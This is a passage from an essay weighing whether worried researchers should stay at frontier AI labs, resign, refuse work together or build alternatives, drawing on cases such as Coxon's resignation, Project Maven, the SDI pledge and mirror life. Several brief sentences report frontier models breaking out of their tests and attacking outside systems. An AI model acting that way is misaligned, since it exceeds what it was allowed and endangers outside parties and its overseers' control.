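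Coxon's thread reached 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Part of the difference is timing, since he resigned soon after the labs' models had broken out of their tests. But senior people still at Anthropic also supported him, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees are the most worried. He said researchers had only “methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior”. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

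So Coxon's resignation drew attention partly because other careful people had stayed. If Hubinger and Marks had resigned a year earlier, Anthropic could have described Coxon as a new employee who had misunderstood the company. Their replies would also have attracted far less attention if he had not resigned first. A resignation probably draws the most attention when the person gives up something by leaving, when people inside can confirm what he says, and when politicians are already listening.

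Marks's remark is also a problem for anyone who plans to stay and work their way up. If the most senior people are the most worried and the company builds anyway, putting careful people in charge is not enough. Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which affected how people heard him. He told an audience at Stanford in November that the shares were "blood money" but that he liked money. After people mocked him for this, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). One of Carlsmith's readers had suggested that shares make outsiders suspicious of a critic but can help him inside a company, where he can tell colleagues that he will lose money too.

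Politicians did respond to the resignation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. On 5 October Coxon testified to New York's city council, along with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had campaigned inside Google before he left. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes proposals to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay and to require checks by outside experts on some systems before anyone uses them in the city. These would be real gains, but they fall far short of the slowdown Coxon wanted, which Congress had not passed by early December.

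Coxon was unsure he had chosen well. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he said at Stanford he felt he was "still shouting into the wind". According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he was not convinced that leaving had given him more impact than staying to do safety research would have, and he did not rule out going back. Ten days later he said only political action would slow the companies, and there was probably not enough time for safety research. His doubts are reasonable, but few safety researchers with four months at a company could have expected to reach so many people by staying.

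Coxon also said that the labs pay “lip service” to slowing down because they fear a mass exodus of staff. Hirschman likewise thought that complaints have more influence when the people making them might leave. If Coxon is right, worried employees already have some influence over what their leaders say, though less over what those leaders do. Anthropic's employees have rarely acted on the threat to leave. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the company's share filing put “regrettable attrition”, meaning departures it would have liked to prevent, at 1 per cent over the year to September.

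### Anthropic's promise to pause

The history of Anthropic's safety policy is a better test of Carlsmith's hopes than any one person's career. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause both the development and the release of more powerful models until safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy that dropped this commitment. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone, which is the argument about less careful people applied to a company.

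Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did, as news reports say, but some promises remain, and what they require depends on what other labs do. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic will no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one, or if Anthropic does not believe it is ahead. The policy's text is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, calls itself a voluntary framework and has an appendix of “Commitments Related to Competitors”.

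Holden Karnofsky, who has worried publicly about AI risk for years, was one of the advocates of this change, and careless people did not force it on the company. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, and he thought that specific commitments had been a mistake and that public goals would work better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change openly but argues that it broke promises that other people had relied on. Some of those people had presumably taken jobs there. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, reportedly resigned partly because of the changes.

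In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had asked what the company really stood for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sets out each man's list of what the company has done. Amodei's includes delaying a model called Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons, a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's includes $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the abandoned commitment to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list involved sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of those decisions.

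Both lists seem fair. Careful leaders made some expensive decisions that less careful ones might not have, and they still raced. Company leaders made almost all the decisions on both lists, so the lists give little evidence of what a newly hired engineer could achieve.

The most recent evidence favours Carlsmith, because Anthropic paused even though it had given up its promise to do so and had just acquired public shareholders. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company was also delaying training.

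The delay in training matters more than a pause on release alone, which would leave Anthropic free to use its models internally, where Coxon and Hubinger expect the most dangerous progress to happen. The delay's effect will depend on how long it lasts. It came after three months of public pressure that someone who left had helped to create, and nobody can say how much credit belongs to him and how much to colleagues who stayed.

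### An illustrative break-even

A simple calculation shows how much good an insider must do to make up for speeding up AI. All the numbers here are assumptions for illustration. Suppose that a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, twice the figure used earlier. Suppose also that an average researcher speeds up AI by 53 minutes a year, the earlier estimate for someone whom nobody would replace. A year has 525,600 minutes, so her work adds this much risk:

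0.02 × 53/525,600 ≈ 0.000002

She therefore does more harm than good unless she cuts the risk in some other way by more than about 2 in a million during that year.

The same sum gives very different answers for different people:

| Person | Time by which AI arrives sooner | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Average researcher, net loss fraction of 0.2 | 11 minutes | 0.4 in a million |
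| Average researcher, no replacement | 53 minutes | 2 in a million |
| Researcher worth a hundred others, no replacement | 3.7 days | 200 in a million |
| Founder of a fourth competing lab | 5 months | 8,300 in a million |

Whether 2 in a million is hard to achieve depends on the job. If a safety team of 100 people cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point over five years, each person would reduce it by 2 in a million a year. That would only just offset the harm from someone who speeds up AI as much as an average researcher does. People whose work has no use in products would reduce the risk by much more than they add to it.

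If someone else would take her place, both the harm and the benefit of her joining shrink. If her replacement would speed up AI as much as she would but be only nine-tenths as good at reducing risk, then her joining adds no speed and reduces risk by the remaining tenth, or 0.2 in a million. The argument about less careful people is most convincing in this case, but it requires a replacement who is certain to come and just as productive.

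An engineer who trains larger models has no such direct benefit to count, however careful she is, so she has to make up the difference through influence. To do that, she needs one chance in 10,000 each year of swinging a decision that lowers the risk by 2 points. A typical engineer's chance is probably much lower. It would be twice as high as she needs in a lab of 5,000 people that faced one such decision a year if everyone had an equal chance of swinging it, but a few executives make most of these decisions, often using information that junior staff never see.

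Senior people have a better chance of reducing the risk, but they also have more added risk to offset. If an executive ordered a pause that delayed the whole field by a month, it would cut the risk by about 1,700 in a million. That equals the risk that a researcher as productive as a hundred others would add in eight years. If the executive had also founded the lab, and so brought AI forward by five months, it would take five such pauses to offset that.

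The result also depends heavily on the assumed value of delay. If an extra year would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the average researcher's bar falls to 0.1 in a million, and almost any useful safety work clears it.

Cutting as much risk as it adds isn't enough to justify a lab job if Ruth could do more good elsewhere. If she could cut the risk by 1 in a million a year at an outside evaluator such as METR, without speeding up AI, a lab job that adds 2 in a million would have to cut more than 3 in a million to be the better choice. Carlsmith thought that if he ever left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be that he had found better work elsewhere.

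## What happens when many researchers refuse together

If one researcher turns down a job at OpenAI, another can take it. If everyone who could do the work turns it down, OpenAI can't fill the job.

Suppose a project needs 100 people and 150 could do the work. If 50 refuse, the lab can still fill every post. Each refusal after that leaves a post empty, so if 80 refuse, the lab is 30 people short. That averages 0.375 empty posts per refuser, although none of the 80 would have emptied a post by refusing alone.

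A field can run out of people who already have the skills, and training more takes years, so a joint refusal probably has most of its effect early on. The formula for the net loss fraction leaves out this shortage, because in it higher pay draws in newcomers at the same rate however many people refuse. A thousand refusals therefore have exactly a thousand times the effect of one under the formula.

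A joint refusal is also harder to misread. An employer can attribute one resignation to tiredness or a better offer, but when hundreds of people make the same demand, their objection is clear.

Refusers also need to know about each other. Ruth may be willing to give up the salary if the project stops, but not if Omar simply takes her place. If Omar feels the same and neither knows about the other, both will accept. A conditional pledge could solve this, with each of the 150 promising to refuse once 80 had signed. But a lab with empty posts will offer more money, so each refuser gives up more pay as more people refuse. If s is 0.2 and d is 1, a refusal by a fifth of the workers would raise pay by roughly 17 per cent, or $83,000 on a salary of $500,000.

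### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff have tried several times to stop its military work, and in 2018 they succeeded with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. Google supplied some of the AI. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the project, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and the total later reached about 4,000. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It then promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

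Bloomberg reported that month that a much smaller group, nine engineers in Google's cloud division, had also refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates sensitive data from other customers' machines. Google needed it to compete for secret contracts, but managers postponed it. Nine people were enough because they were the ones Google had asked to build it. Google now sells isolated systems to governments, so the delay was not permanent.

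Google gave up little money by leaving Maven. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, an amount Google's parent company took in every 35 minutes that year. But managers had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

The work went on without Google. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, took over much of it, and Amazon and Microsoft also won contracts. In 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest therefore moved the work to companies whose staff did not stop it. It may also have delayed Maven a little, but nobody has shown that it did.

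The effect on Google lasted longer. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the protest made Google wary of defence projects in general. Zhang and colleagues surveyed other AI researchers in 2019 and found that 59 per cent supported the decision to leave Maven and 9 per cent opposed it.

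### The end of Google's weapons pledge

Hassabis has said that when he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

Google's cloud division still sold services to armed forces. In May 2024, 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Instead, on 4 February 2025, Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Hassabis then told an interviewer that nothing had changed about the principles, but Turner points out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's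 Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this cannot be right.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products within six months.

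Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a joint letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They accused the government of dividing the companies by making each afraid that the others would give in, and wrote that this works only “if none of us know where the others stand”. They were trying to provide the knowledge that Ruth and Omar lacked. They stated a position and asked their leaders to hold firm, but they did not promise one another to stop work.

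OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway. It said its contract protected the same limits Anthropic had wanted, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes the contract as allowing autonomous kill chains. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Combined pressure from staff and customers seems to have won a concession after the contract was signed.

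### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, the DeepMind safety researcher, first objected to Google's sales of cloud services to suppliers of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed two people in January. He soon petitioned Dean, then the chief scientist, to resist a Pentagon deal that set no limits, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed, according to Turner's own summary. At Turner's request, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

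Turner wanted more. He thought Dean was so important to Google that Dean could win real restrictions by threatening to leave, and told him so over lunch. Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative, with contract language and a body to review military uses. A leading expert in military law praised it, and Hassabis passed it on to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues gave it a first review, but Turner heard nothing more from the senior staff. He also tried outside Google. The leaders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI announced that members would vote on a statement supporting Anthropic. Almost everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour, but the vote never took place.

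On Monday 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had written to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google did not announce the deal internally, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat.

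The contract includes a statement that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that nothing in the contract compels the Pentagon to respect these limits. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks. On the available evidence, the terms are weaker than OpenAI's.

Turner resigned on 9 June without another job lined up. He believes that Dean could have stopped the deal and guesses that Dean never threatened to leave. Dean might well have won better terms, since losing him would have hurt Google badly. But OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon, so Dean could not have kept AI off its secret networks. Google had also seen what happened to Anthropic. When Dean left in August, Pichai said that they were parting on good terms, according to SiliconANGLE's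 *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, thinks tech workers have less power than they had in 2018. Layoffs have made them easier to frighten, and Google has closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that the Maven protesters used. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the deal.

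These are good explanations, but the two protests also differed in what Google stood to lose. When it left Maven, it lost one small contract. By April 2026, a refusal would have put it at odds with a government that had just punished a competitor. The Next Web reports that Google quietly dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms that February, after an internal ethics review, so it could apparently still turn down a particular weapon when it had little to lose.

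By early May about a thousand people had signed the letter to Pichai, but hardly any of them stopped working, and those who left went one at a time. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids, resigned in October, four months after Turner, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. On the day after Google announced the contract, Liguori had used sick leave and holiday to stop work, which she called a personal sick-out. She later concluded that petitions were not enough. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as saying, “We should have gone on strike this year.” She may be right. Turner's defeat is good evidence that petitions no longer sway Google on military work, but much weaker evidence about strikes, because nobody tried one.

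DeepMind's London staff are now trying to organise more formally. In a vote among one union's existing members, 98 per cent backed a bid for recognition, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, and employees threatened "research strikes" in which they would stop work on products such as Gemini. Talks with management failed. On 12 November two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout.

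*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the ballot would cover about 1,200 people and that the organisers want each of them to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That right would make refusal much safer. But British law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays, so the staff would still have to persuade or pressure Google to grant it.

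### The pledge against Star Wars

Physicists and engineers organised a much larger refusal in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By mid-1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments.

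SDI found researchers anyway. Its officials said universities had sent them thousands of applications. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, where few staff had signed. Many of the signers must have worked on subjects that SDI would never have funded, so they had no work to withhold from it.

They had more influence through what they said in public. The case for SDI depended on whether the shield would work, and a large share of the country's best physicists had said that it would not. Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that researchers would need at least another decade to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles.

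The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993, after the United States had spent about $30 billion on it without deploying a missile shield. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and several of the technologies had disappointed, so the pledge probably played only a small part in ending the program. The scientists who signed it may have helped to reduce the research, though they did not stop it.

### The biologists who gave up mirror life

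Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Some biologists hoped to make one to learn about the origin of life and possibly to produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper by 38 scientists in *Science*, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists also published a 299-page technical report and asked funders not to support such work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

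Almost every circumstance favoured this refusal. Few laboratories had the skills, the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and no company was waiting to sell one. Adamala could keep building ordinary synthetic cells, and chemists could keep making individual mirror molecules for medicine. The people giving up the work were its leading experts, so it was hard to accuse them of not understanding it.

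Researchers agree less about whether to stop earlier, before making a mirror ribosome. The ribosome would build mirror proteins and could be useful for making drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. No one determined to break the refusal has tested it yet. So far the refusal has ended some early research, but whether it will prevent a mirror organism depends on what other laboratories do once making one becomes easy.

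### What AI researchers said they would do

Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers in September and October 2019 how they would react if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent would speak out publicly. Among respondents who had already said they opposed such work, 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, 75 per cent would avoid working on the project, and fewer than 1 per cent would do nothing.

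A company that lost 31 per cent of its researchers would be in serious trouble. About 10,200 people on LinkedIn list Google's AI division as their employer, so a loss of 31 per cent would be nearly 3,200 people. Only a handful of people are known to have resigned over the Pentagon contract.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The survey counted threats as well as resignations, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. Only 17 per cent of the 3,030 researchers contacted took part, and academics were more likely to do so than others. Google also sold the Pentagon a general model, not a weapon. In the survey, 58 per cent strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, but only 20 per cent strongly opposed surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent military logistics. An employer can therefore avoid much of the resistance by selling one product for all three purposes.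 Even so, far more people seem willing to say they would resign than to do it.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,171 signatures early on, and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signers warned that automated AI research might speed up progress “beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems”. They wrote that society might need the option to buy time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter ends with a single request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools “needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development”.

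The signers asked for the means to arrange a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself. They did not refuse anything, and none of them promised to stop work if the government ignored them. That made it easy for people who disagreed about what should happen next to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because *Pacing the Frontier* would help establish “common knowledge” that the labs might need to coordinate. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, thought the wording was far too soft.

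OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' support gave the letter far more weight in Washington than the letters to Pichai could have had, but it also meant that the staff were not putting pressure on their own employers.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that about 4 per cent of the three largest labs' employees signed the letter within a day: 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI division. If 4 per cent of the field's researchers stopped work and nobody replaced them, progress would slow by about 2 per cent on the square-root assumption used earlier, or about a week a year. If 31 per cent stopped, the field would lose about two months a year. But many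 of the signers were chief scientists and founders, so a walkout by them would matter much more than one by the same number of typical researchers.

After the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to the letter, but the companies were also investigating their own models' attacks on outside systems, which seems enough to explain them. On 28 August, against the signers' wishes, OpenAI began to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

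In early September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a joint framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman and Musk both backed. The first step was to place independent evaluators inside the labs, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since done. This is a real change. The letter may have made it easier for rivals to agree in public, but Coxon's resignation that week put much more pressure on them.

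The government did not do what the signers had asked. On 29 September President Trump, still opposed to any limits, signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). When officials and companies met again on 3 December, they set deadlines for hiring outside auditors and for controls that stop models from breaking into other systems, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures may well make AI safer, but none gives anyone the means to slow its development, at home or abroad.

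### When a joint refusal works

The four refusals and protests compare as follows:

| Case | Few substitutes | One clear line | No willing rival | Backing from funders or law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | No | Yes | No | No | Google left and other companies took over |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | No | Partly | No | No, the government punished refusal | Google signed |
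| SDI pledge, from 1985 | No | Yes | No | Partly, as Congress cut the requests | Research went on, but no shield followed |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Yes | Yes, for whole organisms | Yes, so far | The scientists asked funders for it | Leading researchers stopped |

We can't tell from four cases how much each condition matters, especially since mirror life met nearly all of them. But Maven suggests that a clear line is enough to change one employer's behaviour, and that the work will continue if a rival is willing to do it. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 supports this. The whole company declined the Pentagon's terms, which is more than any petition has achieved, and the Pentagon bought from its competitors.

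Refusal to build frontier AI meets the condition about substitutes best, at least among the few people who can run the largest training runs. But it lacks a clear line between the work to refuse and the work to accept. "Do not create a mirror organism" is easy to understand, while an engineer who wants to refuse dangerous AI work has to decide whether chip design counts, or safety research that also improves products. Automated AI research, the subject of the July letter, may be the most promising place to draw a line, although coding agents already do a good deal of it.

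Foreign competitors weaken a refusal. If the staff of every American lab walked out, Chinese labs would carry on, only months behind. O'Callahan considers this objection in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) and argues that the Chinese government has as much reason as anyone to want AI under control, and that the difficulty of reaching a verifiable agreement is no reason not to try. He adds that China's leading companies currently publish their models, so outsiders would know if they stopped. That would be a useful warning, but a lab can publish one model while it trains a better one in secret. O'Callahan's argument is a good case for a treaty, but it gives much less support to a walkout by Americans alone, unless the walkout makes a treaty more likely.

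Law could supply the missing backing, though at present it partly hinders the labs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if labs agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat them as competitors conspiring to restrict output. It recommends involving the government and perhaps asking Congress for an exemption. Employees have more freedom, because American antitrust law largely exempts workers who jointly withhold their labour. But American employers can usually hire permanent replacements for strikers, so the strikers again need to be hard to replace.

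Automation makes that less likely each year, because a lab facing a walkout could give the strikers' computing power to its AI agents. The agents would help least with coming up with the main ideas, which people still do best. So for now, a lab would probably suffer more if the people who decide what to try refused together than if a larger number of the engineers who carry it out did.

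## How building an alternative could change what gets built

People who refuse to build frontier AI, alone or together, still have their skills and most of their working lives. The argument for building alternatives says they should use both to work toward a future they would prefer. For that work to change what gets built, the alternative technology has to affect frontier AI in some way.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

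The main idea is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in his paper *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it because he thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but possible to affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, for example, he wanted researchers to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay work that would help someone make biological weapons.

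Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They would speed up three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as a vaccine protects them from a virus. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as a wind turbine can when it replaces a coal plant. This approach works only if someone foresees the danger and can change when the technologies arrive. Sandbrink and his colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

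Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in June 2030 and a good defence against it in December. The world is exposed for six months. Finishing the defence two months sooner shortens the exposure as much as delaying the danger by two months. But work that brings both forward by two months doesn't shorten the exposure, and it leaves less time to pass laws.

One person can usually affect the timing of a small project much more than that of a large one. By the earlier estimate, an average researcher who leaves a field of 5,000 people and isn't replaced delays it by 53 minutes a year. If she joins a project of 40 people and the same square-root rule holds, the project runs √(41/40) times as fast, a gain of about 1.2 per cent, or four and a half days a year. That is more than 120 times the delay to the field. The figure assumes that the project wouldn't otherwise have hired someone as good,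 and the speedup achieves nothing if the project fails.

### How an alternative can win

An alternative can take customers. If a firm buys software that makes its accountants much better at their jobs, it has less reason to buy software that replaces them. Arriving first helps, because buyers retrain their staff and reorganise their work around whatever they adopt, which is the momentum Hughes described. An alternative may also get cheaper as more people use it.

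An alternative can set a standard that other companies have to follow. In early 1993 the University of Minnesota said it would charge some users of Gopher, then a popular way to find documents on the internet. That April the physics laboratory CERN gave up its rights to the code of the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there. Programmers moved to the Web, and companies that had no part in creating it have followed its open formats ever since.

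An alternative with a small share of the market can still show regulators that a rule is workable, though it can't make them enforce it. In 1970 the United States told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about five years. Detroit's manufacturers said they couldn't do it in time. In late 1972 a new Honda engine met the standard in government tests, which made Detroit's claim hard to believe. Regulators still gave the industry an extra year.

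### Solar power

Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and for years hardly anyone except satellite builders could afford one. Solar panels then followed a learning curve, in which the price falls by roughly the same percentage each time total output doubles. If the price starts at P₀ and falls by a fraction r with each doubling, then after n doublings it is:

P = P₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

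Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, puts the price of panels in 1976 at $106 per watt in 2019 dollars, when the world had installed about 0.3 megawatts. By 2019 the price was 38 cents and the total was about 580,000 megawatts, which is nearly 21 doublings. So:

0.38 = 106 × (1 − r)^20.9, which gives r ≈ 0.24

Analysts usually put r closer to 20 per cent, because they fit a line through all the years, not just the first and last. The difference compounds over 21 doublings, and at 20 per cent the 2019 price would have been about $1.

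The early doublings were cheap. The first doubling after 1976 took another 0.3 megawatts, which cost about $32 million at the 1976 price, whereas the next doubling after 2019 took another 580,000 megawatts. Someone who supports an alternative early can therefore move it far down its cost curve for relatively little money.

Engineers deserve part of the credit. By the early 2020s most new panels used a more efficient kind of cell that Martin Green's group at the University of New South Wales had developed in the 1980s. One of his former students, Shi Zhengrong, founded Suntech in 2001 and helped start mass production in China. But output doubled only because people bought the panels, and for decades sales depended on governments. Japan began subsidising panels for homes in 1994. From 2000 German law guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, many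 times the wholesale price of electricity, and German customers paid for it through their bills. Chinese local governments and state banks supported the factories. We can't tell from the curve alone how much of the fall in price came from producing more panels, since researchers were improving the cells in the same years and cheaper panels also sell better.

Drago calls renewable energy one of the most profound cases of differential technological development in history, and wants engineers to build its equivalent in AI. He says renewables supply close to half of the world's electricity, but in 2025 they supplied about a third, with dams the largest source. Solar supplied about 7 per cent in 2024, a year in which the world also burned a record amount of coal. Solar is a very successful alternative, but about seventy years after its invention it has so far mostly added to fossil fuels instead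 of replacing them, and AI is moving far too fast to wait that long.

### Richard Stallman and free software

Stallman was a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, where people freely shared their code. In the early 1980s companies hired away most of his colleagues, and new computers came with software that users couldn't read or change. In an essay for the book *Open Sources* (1999), he recalled that he could have made money writing such software, but he expected to look back on a career spent building walls between people. He could also have left the field, which would have kept his skills from doing harm but wasted them. So he asked what program he could write that would let people share again, and he chose an operating system. He announced it as GNU in September 1983 and resigned from MIT in January 1984 so that the university couldn't claim the rights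 to it.

He and his collaborators wrote a text editor, a compiler and many other tools. In 1989 he published the General Public License, which lets anyone use, change and sell a program, as long as those who distribute a changed version pass on its source code and the same rights. The license was probably his most important invention, because it stopped companies from taking free code, improving it and selling the result as a closed product.

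By 1991 GNU still had no working kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and processor. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote one called Linux and put it under Stallman's licence the following year. In 2001 the engineer David Wheeler estimated that one version of the combined system contained 30 million lines of code and would have taken a company about 8,000 person-years and more than $1 billion to write. Stallman did a tiny part of that work, but the project and its licence had brought together the work of a great many others.

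Linux now runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most web servers and every Android phone. It displaced the expensive versions of Unix that companies once sold, but not Windows, which still runs most desktop computers. Users of online services generally can't read or change the software behind them. The licence applies when a company distributes a program, not when it runs a modified version on its own servers, so Google and Amazon could build closed services on free software. Frontier labs also train their models on Linux machines. Stallman's alternative succeeded, but it also lowered costs for companies whose products he objects to.

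Others might have built a free operating system without Stallman. Torvalds said in 1993 that Linux would probably never have happened if 386BSD, a free system based on work at Berkeley, had been available when he started. But Berkeley's licence, unlike Stallman's, let companies release closed versions of the code. Stallman therefore probably had more effect on the terms of free software than on whether it existed. Similarly, someone who builds an alternative to frontier AI may achieve more by setting an unusual rule about who controls a model than by adding one more model.

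### Drago's programme

Drago wants engineers to build AI that helps a person do a task (augmentation) instead of AI that does the task without the person (automation). He expects automation to create what he calls a countermarket, much as McDonald's helped create demand for the weight-loss drug Ozempic. In this market, people whose jobs are at risk would pay for tools that keep them employable.

He would start by giving each person a model that is trained on their own data and works only for them. His company, Workshop Labs, is building this. The model would learn details of the person's work that general models lack, give them advice they could trust, and negotiate and trade on their behalf. Because they would control it, they would keep what it earned. His essay gives no figures for the company's money, staff or customers, so it explains the idea but isn't evidence that the company will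 succeed.

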